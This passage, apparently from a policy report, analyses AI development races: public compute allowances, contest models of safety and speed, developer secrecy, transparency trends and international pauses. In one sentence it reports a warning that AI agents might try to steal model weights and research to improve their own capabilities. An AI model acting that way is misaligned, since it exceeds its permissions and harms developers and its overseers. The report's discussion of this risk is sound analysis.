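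The case is most relevant to a government considering funding its own AI laboratory and publishing everything the laboratory learns. Private developers could use that work to cut their costs and still race to sell something better before the public laboratory caught up. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a public project can make private firms more cautious, assumes that the project puts safety first, whereas the Human Genome Project prioritized speed. James Watson, the first head of NIH's part of the project, said it was essentially immoral not to finish the sequence as fast as possible.

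## Giving developers equal access to public compute

A government that doesn't want to run an AI laboratory could instead build computers and let every developer use them on the same terms. Equal access could mean four policies: a free allowance for everyone, a lower price for everyone, help for developers who are behind, or a public machine that replaces private ones. Only replacing private machines reliably slows developers down. None of the four changes decisiveness (r), so a given lead counts for as much as before.

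### Four kinds of equal access

The figures for these policies are calculated from the Tullock function, not taken from a published study. Two equal developers compete for a prize of 1 at r = 1, and each unit of compute costs 1. Without public compute, each developer buys 0.25 units.

Suppose the government gives each developer a free allowance b. A developer's chance of winning depends on all the compute it uses, whoever paid for it:

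p1 = (x1 + b) / (x1 + x2 + 2b)

An extra unit of compute still costs each developer 1, so each still stops at a total of 0.25. With an allowance of b = 0.1, each developer buys 0.15 units instead of 0.25, which saves it money but doesn't change how much compute it uses. If b is above 0.25, developers buy nothing and use the whole allowance, so an allowance of 0.4 raises each developer's compute by 60%.

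An allowance can also make a race look less intense than it is. With b = 0.2, each developer spends only 0.05, and if one doubled its spending, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to just 54.5%. Officials who estimated r from private budgets would get 0.26, even though r is still 1 and the developers use as much compute as before.

A lower price has a much larger effect. If the government pays half the cost of every unit, each developer still spends 0.25 of its own money but uses 0.5 units instead of 0.25, and the government pays the other 0.25. Spending the same public money on free allowances would leave compute unchanged, because an allowance doesn't make the last unit cheaper.

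Helping only the developer that is behind is a form of levelling, which can raise total effort. A lower compute price for the laggard raises the total immediately, but a free allowance raises it only once it exceeds what the laggard would have bought anyway. If the laggard pays twice as much for compute as the leader, that threshold is 0.111 units. A larger allowance also makes the leader buy more. With an allowance of 0.2, the leader raises its own compute from 0.222 to 0.247, and the total rises from 0.333 to 0.447.

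The government could instead require developers to do all their research on a public machine and sell each an equal share at cost. If each share is 0.1, total compute between two equal developers falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Each still has an even chance of winning, and its expected gain rises from 0.25 to 0.4 because it spends less. In the example with a laggard, the same shares reduce total compute from 0.333 to 0.2 and raise the laggard's chance of winning from 33% to 50%.

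| Policy for two equal developers | Each developer spends | Government spends per developer | Compute each developer uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Free allowance of 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Free allowance of 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Half price | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Shared pool, 0.1 each | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The pool slows developers because it caps their compute, and the same cap without a public machine would slow them just as much. A public machine may make the cap easier to enforce, since its operators can see who uses it and for how long. Developers would have a strong reason to cheat, because one that secretly added 0.116 units of its own compute would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 68%. The cap also has to be tight, because a share above 0.25 wouldn't restrain anyone in this example. In a very decisive race between unequal developers, a loose cap could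 increase effort, as Che and Gale found for limits on lobbying.

Free allowances displace private purchases only if developers can move compute between uses and buy as much as they want. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, customers and other uses. But Anthropic also says that its demand for compute has historically exceeded its supply. A developer that can obtain only 0.15 units would add a free allowance of 0.1 to them and move faster as a result.

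Whether the industry as a whole would speed up depends on where the government gets the chips. If it buys from the same limited supply as the developers, fewer chips are left for them. Nvidia's finance chief said in November 2025 that cloud providers had sold out, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*.

### When cheaper compute makes AI safer

Developers can spend extra compute on safety, so more compute isn't always more dangerous. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. If a developer puts X_p into performance and X_s into safety, it achieves

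performance = B·X_p^β

safety = A·X_s^α / performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how strongly compute raises safety and performance. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Safety is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one.

Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, so the model is a Tullock contest in compute with r = β. If a disaster happens, nobody gets the prize and every developer suffers a further loss.

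When the developers are identical, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price of compute improves safety if θ is above α/β and reduces it if θ is below. This is because, in their formulas, multiplying both uses of compute by c multiplies safety by c^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5, doubling both uses lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by 16% if θ = 1.5 and raises them by 19% if θ = 0.5. A discount for everyone would therefore reduce safety in the first case and improve it in the second. Researchers know much less about how safety improves with compute than about how performance does, so a government can't yet tell which case applies.

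In the model, the safest policy is to give only one developer almost free compute, rather than giving all developers equal access. The chance of a disaster then falls towards zero, because the rivals can barely compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely, since the favoured developer may improve performance faster than safety. The result assumes that developers want performance only to win. A developer that valued better AI for its own sake would keep improving performance even without a serious rival.

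Jensen and colleagues also ask which developer to help when the government can afford only a moderate subsidy. In their example, one developer gets twice as much performance from the same compute, and the government can halve the price of compute for either one. If θ is fairly high, which they consider more likely, helping the stronger developer is safer. Its larger lead lets it spend on safety, whereas a weaker developer that gets help still has a strong reason to skimp on safety. At even higher values of θ, helping neither is safest. Helping the weaker developer can be safer when θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins.

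Subsidising the more careful developer isn't reliably safer either. It helps if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival greatly underestimates how hard safety is. But if the two developers differ only a little, the subsidy can reduce safety by making the rival cut corners to keep up. When "careful" means fearing the cost of a disaster more, it is often better to subsidise the less careful developer, because the careful one will give up less safety under pressure.

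Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically at many chosen values, but did not prove them. In the model, compute is the only input, and developers choose once, knowing everything about one another. Developers also can't enter or leave the race, which is a serious gap because public compute may attract newcomers. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying discounts for developers that promise a certain level of safety. This condition would make a subsidy's effect depend less on θ, if someone could check that developers kept their promises.

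### An experiment on falling behind

The model gives a reason not to help laggards, but losing developers might take more risks if nobody helps them. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people recruited online and matched in 172 pairs.

Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, which the players split if they tied. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of Unsafe choices,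 up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The results supported neither of the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference, and people's general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

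The result about falling behind comes from later, exploratory analysis. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 34% higher for each step they were behind, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. The estimate barely passes the usual test for statistical significance (p = 0.048), and it fails when the analysis leaves out what participants did in the first round (p = 0.113). Averaged over all situations, participants who were behind were no more likely to choose Unsafe than those who were ahead. The rival's last move mattered more. Participants who had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching if their rival had just played Unsafe.

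The experiment gives some support to helping laggards, but it did not test any form of help. Even if the estimate is right, closing the gap might hardly change overall risk, because it would affect both sides. The analysis treats being ahead as the opposite of being behind, so bringing a laggard one step closer would lower its odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% and raise the leader's by about 34%.

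Participants also risked only their own earnings, whereas a catastrophe in AI would hurt everyone. Players responded most strongly to their rival's last move, so public compute would probably do more good if it came with safety conditions for both sides than if it only narrowed the gap.

### How large the public programmes are

These policies can affect the frontier race only if the public machines are large enough to matter to a frontier developer. The best guess of Epoch AI, a research organisation, is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had compute equivalent to fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, or at most about 1.3 million each on average.

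The table compares public machines with that average. It counts Nvidia's GH200 as one H100 and the older A100 as about a third of one.

| Public resource | Capacity | Share of 1.3 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| US: National AI Research Resource pilot | Roughly 5,000 H100s | 0.4% |
| UK: Isambard-AI | 5,448 GH200s | 0.4% |
| Italy: Leonardo | 13,824 A100s | 0.3% |
| Germany: JUPITER | About 24,000 GH200s | 1.8% |
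| EU: one planned gigafactory | About 100,000 advanced chips | 7.5% or more |
| California: CalCompute | No size set | – |

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which connects researchers with computers, data and models from public agencies and companies. According to NSF, the NAIRR pilot has supported over 800 research projects since 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated the pilot's capacity at roughly 5,000 H100s. Scientists also use those machines for simulations and other work.

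*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that in September 2026 NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre for NAIRR. The money pays for coordination, training and a national portal. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that NAIRR still has no permanent legal basis, although senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to provide one.

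NSF is also setting up up to ten regional hubs to give researchers, students and educators more access to compute. It puts the programme at $100 million, but its own money will pay for coordination and training, while universities, states, donors and companies contribute the machines. xAI's Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and a hardware cost of $7 billion, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). At that price per chip, $100 million would buy fewer than 3,000 chips, even if all of it went on hardware.

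California has not yet settled what CalCompute, its proposed public computing cluster, will be. A state law signed in September 2025 orders a consortium to design it and report by January 2027, but only if the legislature provides the money.

Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer opened in Bristol in July 2025, mainly for researchers. The government has promised to expand its public AI compute twentyfold by 2030. Twenty machines of that size would have about 109,000 chips, or 8% of the number a leading developer had in 2025.

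The EU's AI factories offer researchers, start-ups and small companies technical help and time on public supercomputers. The planned gigafactories would be much larger. In February 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion towards up to five of them, which it wants European companies to use for training very large models. If each of its 100,000 chips matched 2.5 H100s, a gigafactory would provide almost a fifth of the compute a leading developer had at the end of 2025, though that developer will have more by the time a gigafactory opens.

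Apart from the planned gigafactories, these programmes serve different users from those in the frontier race. Ellen Zegura, who leads the NSF's computing directorate, said the foundation will be "priced out" of the very highest capacities and aims for the level below, FedScoop reports. Frontier companies take part in NAIRR as donors, with OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia among its private partners (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*).

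A shared pool that replaced private compute would have to be much larger than the NAIRR pilot. If the three developers used 4 million H100s between them, a pool that cut their compute by 60%, as in the earlier example, would still need 1.6 million. That pool would be 320 times the size of the pilot and would cost about $56 billion at Colossus's price per chip. Renting or taking over existing machines might be more realistic than building new ones. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute.

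### Calming the race or adding racers

Public compute could slow a race by making it less damaging to lose. A developer that loses may also lose its investors and then be unable to afford chips. Suppose the government promised any losing developer enough compute to keep serving its customers. At r = 1, each of two equal developers uses compute equal to a quarter of the difference in value between winning and losing. A promise worth 0.2 to the loser would reduce that difference from 1 to 0.8, and so cut each developer's compute from 0.25 to 0.2. A compute allowance during the race doesn't have this effect, because the winner receives it too.

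Public machines could also supply some of the compute for safety research without taking any from customers. In Gan's model of a single regulated developer, moving compute from customers to safety research early in the takeoff period lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any advance in capability. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff.

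But free compute for safety can also displace a developer's own. The developer can cut its safety budget by the amount it receives, in which case the grant adds nothing unless it exceeds that budget. Giving the compute to outside researchers avoids this, since most of them have no comparable budget to cut. The public machines are also closer in size to a developer's safety budget than to its total compute. At Gan's 5% safety share, a developer with 1.3 million H100s uses about 67,000 for safety, roughly 13 times the NAIRR pilot.

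Public compute may add racers by making entry worthwhile for firms that are not yet competing. Suppose entering the race costs 0.15 on top of compute. A third equal developer would then stay out, because it could expect to gain only 0.111 from competing. A free allowance of 0.05 for every developer raises that gain to 0.161, so the third developer enters and total compute rises from 0.5 to 0.667. The allowances therefore speed up the race by a third, though they would have changed nothing if the number of developers had been fixed at two.

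Adding developers also makes restraint harder. In Gan's model of competing developers, a fourth equal developer raises the hurdle for accepting a month's delay from 8.3% to 10.6% if the prize and each developer's business keep their value. Each developer then races harder, provided the newcomer doesn't add to the industry's total hazard at a given research share. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also gives a reason not to add firms, unless the newcomer is a cautious public project.

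Today's public computers are too small for anyone to enter the frontier race with them, but they may prepare future entrants. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* lists start-ups and small businesses among the intended users. Zegura wants researchers to stay "in shooting distance" of the top so that a tested idea has a path to "a big playing field". That aim is good for science and competition, but it is a drawback for a government that wants a slower race.

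Public machines are more likely to add competitors to the AI race as they approach the frontier. Size alone won't make them slow the race, which depends on other conditions, such as a cap on private compute or a promise to help only the losers. The gigafactories are the clearest test of this. If European companies use them to train frontier models while American developers keep all their own chips, more developers will be racing and none will have a new reason to slow down.

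## How developers make the race more decisive through secrecy

Developers can raise the value of a lead by keeping their research secret, whereas public compute leaves that value unchanged. If two equal developers stop sharing half their results, their spending rises as much as it would if r in the Tullock function tripled, even though secrecy doesn't change r itself.

### Why each developer withholds

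The payoffs below follow from the earlier sharing formulas and don't come from a published study. Two equal developers compete for a prize of 1 at r = 1. Each first decides whether to share half its results or none. Each then sees the other's decision and chooses how much to spend. The table shows a developer's expected payoff, which is its chance of winning minus its spending.

| | Rival shares half | Rival shares nothing |
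|---|---|---|
| Developer shares half | 0.417 | 0.24 |
| Developer shares nothing | 0.44 | 0.25 |

As before, each developer spends 0.083 if both share, 0.16 if only one shares, and 0.25 if neither does. When only one shares, the one that withholds wins 60% of the time.

Each developer therefore does better by withholding, whatever its rival does, so both withhold, although they would both gain by sharing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and here it triples total spending from 0.167 to 0.5.

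Developers gain little by withholding, however. A developer that withholds gains 0.023 if its rival shares and 0.01 if its rival doesn't, so a fine worth 2.5% of the prize would make sharing the better choice either way. Developers that expected to meet in many similar contests might not need the fine, because withholding once would gain a developer 0.023, but if sharing then broke down, each would lose 0.167 in every later contest. Both remedies depend on someone noticing what a developer hasn't published, which is hard to do.

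The dilemma changes in a more decisive contest. At r = 2, a developer whose rival shares gets 0.408 by withholding and 0.333 by sharing. If the rival withholds, sharing yields 0.024 and withholding yields nothing, because when both withhold, their combined spending equals the value of the prize. Each developer therefore wants the other to be the one that shares.

A developer that is far ahead may not want to exchange results at all. At r = 1, the stronger side gains from mutual sharing only if ω is above about 0.41, however much the two share. With ω = 0.5, sharing half of all results raises the stronger developer's payoff from 0.444 to 0.481. With ω = 0.2, the same sharing lowers its payoff from 0.694 to 0.565, so it would oppose a sharing rule even if it were sure its rival would obey.

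Such a leader might still share in return for something other than research. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact can be self-enforcing, meaning that neither side gains by breaking it. The pact resembles the nuclear bargain in which countries forgo weapons in exchange for civilian technology.

### What developers stopped publishing

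Leading developers used to explain their methods in detail. The Institute for Progress points out that OpenAI described the architecture, training recipe and data of GPT-3 in 2020, and that in 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws, which show how a model's performance depends on its compute, data and design. But OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method, citing both competition and safety as reasons.

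Outsiders now know little about some of the most important methods. One is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a computer can check. The Institute for Progress considers it a key driver of recent progress, but says people outside the companies still don't understand well how its scale affects what models can do.

Google DeepMind kept publishing for longer, then tightened its rules. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now", according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's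 language models, in 2017.

The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year and that the rules spared researchers wasted effort, according to Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides Google DeepMind Reportedly Slows Research Publications to Sharpen Competitive Edge*. Both accounts can be true, because a laboratory can publish hundreds of papers and still hold back the few that would help its rivals most. By the earlier calculation, a six-month delay on all findings would leave 45% of them private at the end of Gan's 18-month takeoff.

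Developers also hide some of what their models write. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and a rival could train its own model on that text. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning and cited competitive advantage as one reason.

OpenAI similarly released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but kept those of GPT-3 private and sold access to the model instead. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026, the four highest-ranked models on a widely used index all had closed weights and the next four had open weights.

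The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest measure of the change. Academic researchers score companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models. The average was 37 in 2023 (Exame, *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, 2026), rose to 58 in 2024, and fell to 40 in the latest edition, published in December 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google released its documents on Gemini 2.5 late.

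The fall in the average score overstates the decline in transparency. The researchers revised their criteria in 2025 and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. The high score in 2024 was also partly due to the researchers' requests for information. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024) reports that developers disclosed new information on an average of 16 indicators each when asked. The index also counts information such as energy use, which would hardly help a rival build a better model.

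The index's details are more useful for judging spillover. Companies disclose little about their training data and compute, information that would help rivals. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, firms that sell mainly to businesses score about five times as many points as other firms on these and other inputs to a model. IBM scored 95 overall and was the only company to describe its training data well enough for others to replicate it.

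Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on each company's priorities, not on incentives across the industry. This doesn't necessarily contradict the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone withholds, because IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model and so gives up much less by publishing than OpenAI or Google would.

### What the newer disclosures reveal

Some developers have moved towards openness. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 and a paper on how it had trained the model. Mozilla reports that a major American laboratory returned to open weights in the summer of 2026. But none of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla examined came with a full recipe for the training data, so a rival can run and adapt such a model without learning how to build the next one.

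Other disclosures reveal even less about methods. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish frameworks for managing serious risks, but the Institute for Progress notes that neither law requires disclosures specific to automated AI research. Anthropic has published measurements of how well its models handle its staff's research tasks, which show its progress without revealing the methods behind it.

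Companies can also gain by announcing progress. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists motives that economists have studied, such as showing strength, persuading cautious rivals to leave, and preventing others from patenting the same idea. In the paper's own model, firms can hide an intermediate success, and they let rivals benefit from it only if it comes soon after the race begins. AI developers' openness before 2023 and their later secrecy fit this pattern, but a rise in the value of the market would also explain the change.

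### Hiding how far ahead a developer is

A company can keep its methods secret while announcing what its best model can do, or publish a method while hiding a much stronger model. Hiding its findings limits how much rivals can copy, and hiding how strong its best model is makes it harder for them to tell that it is pulling ahead.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how hidden progress affects restraint. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to top speed, and a firm that pauses can start again. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of top speed. A disaster that ends both firms' profits is possible only when the leading firm's technology is beyond what this knowledge can handle.

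The firms can avoid the danger if both develop at speed g. Each has a reason to speed up, because its profits grow at rate α with its own technology and shrink at rate β with its rival's. It holds back because it knows its rival would race in response.

Suppose now that each new model stays hidden for a time L until its maker deploys it. A firm that speeds up in secret gains a lead of (1 − g)·L before its rival finds out. The rival then races too, but since neither can exceed top speed, the lead lasts. If the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leader is beyond the safe level, and ρ is the discount rate, Fudenberg and Koh's expression for the payoff from cheating simplifies to

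B(L) = (1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b

where a = ρ − α + βg + λ and b = ρ − α + β + λ. The first term covers the period before the rival reacts, and the second covers everything afterwards. When λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, restraint can last only if B(L) is no more than 1/(ρ − g(α − β)), the payoff from continued restraint.

This example uses illustrative values of α = 0.4, β = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2 per year, and g = 0.5. With these values, a year at top speed raises a firm's own profit by about half and cuts its rival's by about a quarter.

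| Hazard per year beyond the safe level | Longest lag at which restraint can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None, even if the lag is very short |
| 6% | 5 months |
| 10% | 2.4 years |
| 20% or more | Any lag |

Hidden progress matters most when the danger is moderate. When the danger is low, firms race even if they can see almost everything, and when it is high, fear of disaster is enough to restrain them. In between, developers could make restraint easier by letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, working inside the companies. This doesn't guarantee restraint, because whatever the information lag, their economic model also has an equilibrium in which both firms race.

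Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can even do harm. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can't restart once they stop. They find that the firms may race forever if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped. But when the firms only partly trust each other to be rational, somewhat faster detection tempts each to wait for the other to stop first. This can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop immediately, and detection has to become faster still to restore it.

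### When knowing a rival's position raises the risk

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) ask whether states take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are. In their model, two states compete to build a dangerous military technology. Each starts with a research capability and gives up some performance to make the technology safer. The winner deploys the technology, and the winner's chosen safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. The odds of winning depend on the gap in performance, as in Hirshleifer's difference form, with a decisiveness parameter m in place of k.

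If each state knows only its own capability, stronger states choose more safety and weaker ones take more risk. If both capabilities are public, the gap between them determines how much risk the states take. Suppose the slightest lead wins and each state values a safe victory by its rival a tenth as much as its own. A leader with a capability advantage of 0.45 chooses a safety level of 0.5. If its advantage is 0.09, it chooses a safety level of 0.1 and accepts a 90% chance of disaster.

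Public knowledge therefore makes states safer when they are far apart and more reckless when they are close. In the main example, it is riskier than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. At m = 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. As m falls, closely matched states have less to gain from cutting safety, so knowing that they are close quickly becomes less harmful.

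Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production in the late 1950s, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. The United States built up rapidly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Accurate information might have prevented some of this buildup. But the public launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 showed the Americans that a close rival had moved ahead, and they hurried to launch their own within four months. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme and avoided starting a regional race. These cases help to explain the model but don't test it, because they differed in many other ways.

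The two models give conflicting results partly because they allow rivals to respond in different ways. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states choose their safety level once, so neither can punish the other for racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other and react, so information can help them keep a bargain. Announcing that two developers are nearly tied could therefore make a very decisive race more dangerous if they have no agreement to slow down. If they do have one, an evaluator could report whether each is keeping to the agreed pace without publishing how capable their AI systems are.

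Even honest reporting may leave rivals unsure of their position. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capability as they would planes or missiles, and that tests of it are often inaccurate. Two sides could look at the same results and both believe they were ahead.

### Reasons other than winning

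Developers also have good reasons to keep some things secret. In November 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to security customers it had approved, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In testing, the model had found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser. Criminals could use the same ability to break into computers.

Theft is another concern. The Institute for Progress expects model weights and research advances to become more valuable to foreign intelligence services and rival companies as AI research becomes automated. It also warns that AI agents might try to steal weights and research advances to improve their own capabilities. But it thinks companies could safely publish more about the general science of AI, except for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies lack, because most leading developers in the United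 States and China probably know the rest already.

These reasons don't explain everything that developers withhold. DeepMind also held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Publishing it would have embarrassed Google without making an attack easier. Competition also explains a six-month embargo better than fear of misuse does. A dangerous method is usually still dangerous six months later, unless it relies on a security flaw that someone has fixed in the meantime.

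A government could use this difference to test a developer's motives. A developer that calls a finding too dangerous to publish but refuses to share it even with a few vetted rivals is probably protecting its lead.

### How long secrets last

Secrecy makes a race more decisive only if rivals don't learn the secrets anyway. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, and cites an Epoch AI estimate of about four months. Among the leading closed models, the top position changes often. PYMNTS reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's newest model overtook Google's on the index that both companies cite.

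At Gan's κ of 0.075, a four-month lead over one rival gives a developer a 57% chance of winning. If better secrecy doubled the lead to eight months, the chance would rise to 65%, still far from a certain win.

Comparisons of released models can understate a lead, because a developer may have a much stronger model that it hasn't deployed. They also can't show how much the gap would change if developers published everything, because rivals may have caught up by copying, by making the same discoveries independently, or by buying more chips.

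Leaks through departing employees are the hardest to stop. California, where many leading developers are based, doesn't enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. New recruits can't legally bring confidential files, but they bring a sense of which experiments worked or failed, the kind of practical knowledge that Du Pont hired German chemists to supply.

DeepMind's experience shows that a publication policy may do little to protect a lead. By August 2026 the company had lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic, and several prominent researchers had left, according to Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). Three of its engineers blamed delays to its main model on the company's failure to prioritise coding. The publication embargo may have slowed rivals a little, but it couldn't make up for the wrong priorities.

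The sharing formula gives a rough idea of how leaks limit the effect of secrecy. Suppose two equal developers publish nothing, but 30% of each one's research still reaches the other through recruits and copying. At r = 1, each spends 0.135, compared with 0.25 if nothing leaked and 0.083 if half of all research were shared. Secrecy therefore raises spending by about 60% from the level with half of research shared, whereas it would triple spending if nothing leaked. A rule that brought sharing up to half would cut spending by 38%, rather than by the two thirds it would cut without leaks.

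## Sharing at home while competing with foreign rivals

American law can regulate how research spreads between American developers, but it can't regulate a Chinese developer that copies that research. Congress could require two American developers to publish half their findings, but it couldn't make the Chinese developer publish anything in return. A sharing duty would therefore bind only the American competitors, and it may affect whether they or their foreign rivals win.

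### Two contests in one race

Suppose two home developers and one foreign developer compete for a prize of 1 at r = 1. If e1 and e2 are the home developers' effective efforts and eF is the foreign developer's, the first home developer's chance of winning is

p1 = [e1 / (e1 + e2)] × [(e1 + e2) / (e1 + e2 + eF)]

The first bracket represents the contest between the home developers, and the second represents the contest between the home group and the foreign rival. Sharing at home makes the first bracket respond less to what a home developer spends, but it doesn't make the contest with the foreign rival any less decisive.

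The table extends the earlier sharing formulas to this race. The home developers share half their research with each other. Foreign leakage is the part of this shared research that also reaches the foreign developer.

| Case | Spending by each home developer | Foreign spending | Foreign effective effort | Chance that a home developer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 67% |
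| Sharing, no foreign leakage | 0.109 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 57% |
| Sharing, half leaks abroad | 0.095 | 0.201 | 0.249 | 53% |
| Sharing, all leaks abroad | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.25 | 50% |

Even if no research leaks abroad, home spending falls by about half. The foreign developer then faces weaker competition and spends a little more, so the home group loses ten percentage points. With leakage, it loses up to seven more. In all three sharing cases, the foreign developer's effective effort rises by 10% to 13%, so the rule slows only the developers it applies to.

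A government that treats its industry as a single side can use the one-way leakage formula instead. As before, if half of home research reaches an equal foreign rival, both sides cut their spending from 0.25 to 0.16, and the home side wins 40% of the time instead of 50%. The home side's payoff falls only from 0.25 to 0.24, because its lower spending nearly offsets its lower chance of winning. The foreign side's payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.44.

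These payoffs are based on what a victory is worth to a developer. For a government that values it three times as much, perhaps for military reasons, the payoff would fall from 1.25 to 1.04. Developers might therefore be almost indifferent to a leak that their government considers serious.

### When two states would rather stop

States could also agree to pause. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states each choose to race or pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. Each state loses C in a catastrophe. A racing state that wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, while a pausing state never does. A state that races while its rival pauses gains an extra 0.15 of capability.

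When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is uncertainty about the technology. This is Hirshleifer's difference form with k = 1/σ, so more uncertainty means a less decisive contest. A lead of 0.1 gives a 73% chance of winning when σ = 0.1 and a 62% chance when σ = 0.2.

Let q be the chance that a state's rival would win if both made the same choice. If the rival has paused, the state prefers to pause too when

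C ≥ (W/0.15)·(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))·q − 1

If the rival is racing, the state prefers to pause when

C ≥ (0.85·W/0.15)·(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)·q − 1

The next table applies these conditions to a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) in which the loss from a catastrophe is twice the value of a safe win (C = 2).

| Frontrunner's lead Δ | Uncertainty σ | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | Both pause, or both race |
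| 0.1 | 0.1 | Both race |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | Both pause |

Doubling the uncertainty changes the outcome from a certain race to a joint pause. Reducing W from 1 to 0.7 in the second row has a weaker effect, because it makes a joint pause stable but leaves the joint race stable too.

Leakage to foreign rivals would shrink the lead, Δ, and whether that helps depends on how large the lead was to begin with. Cutting it from 0.1 to zero makes a joint pause possible, but cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 makes a frontrunner that would have paused alone start racing again.

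Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each state as a single player, although people and organisations within it have their own aims. A government might want to pause while its developers still had strong reasons to race one another, so it would have to deal with the domestic contest separately.

### How fast research crosses borders

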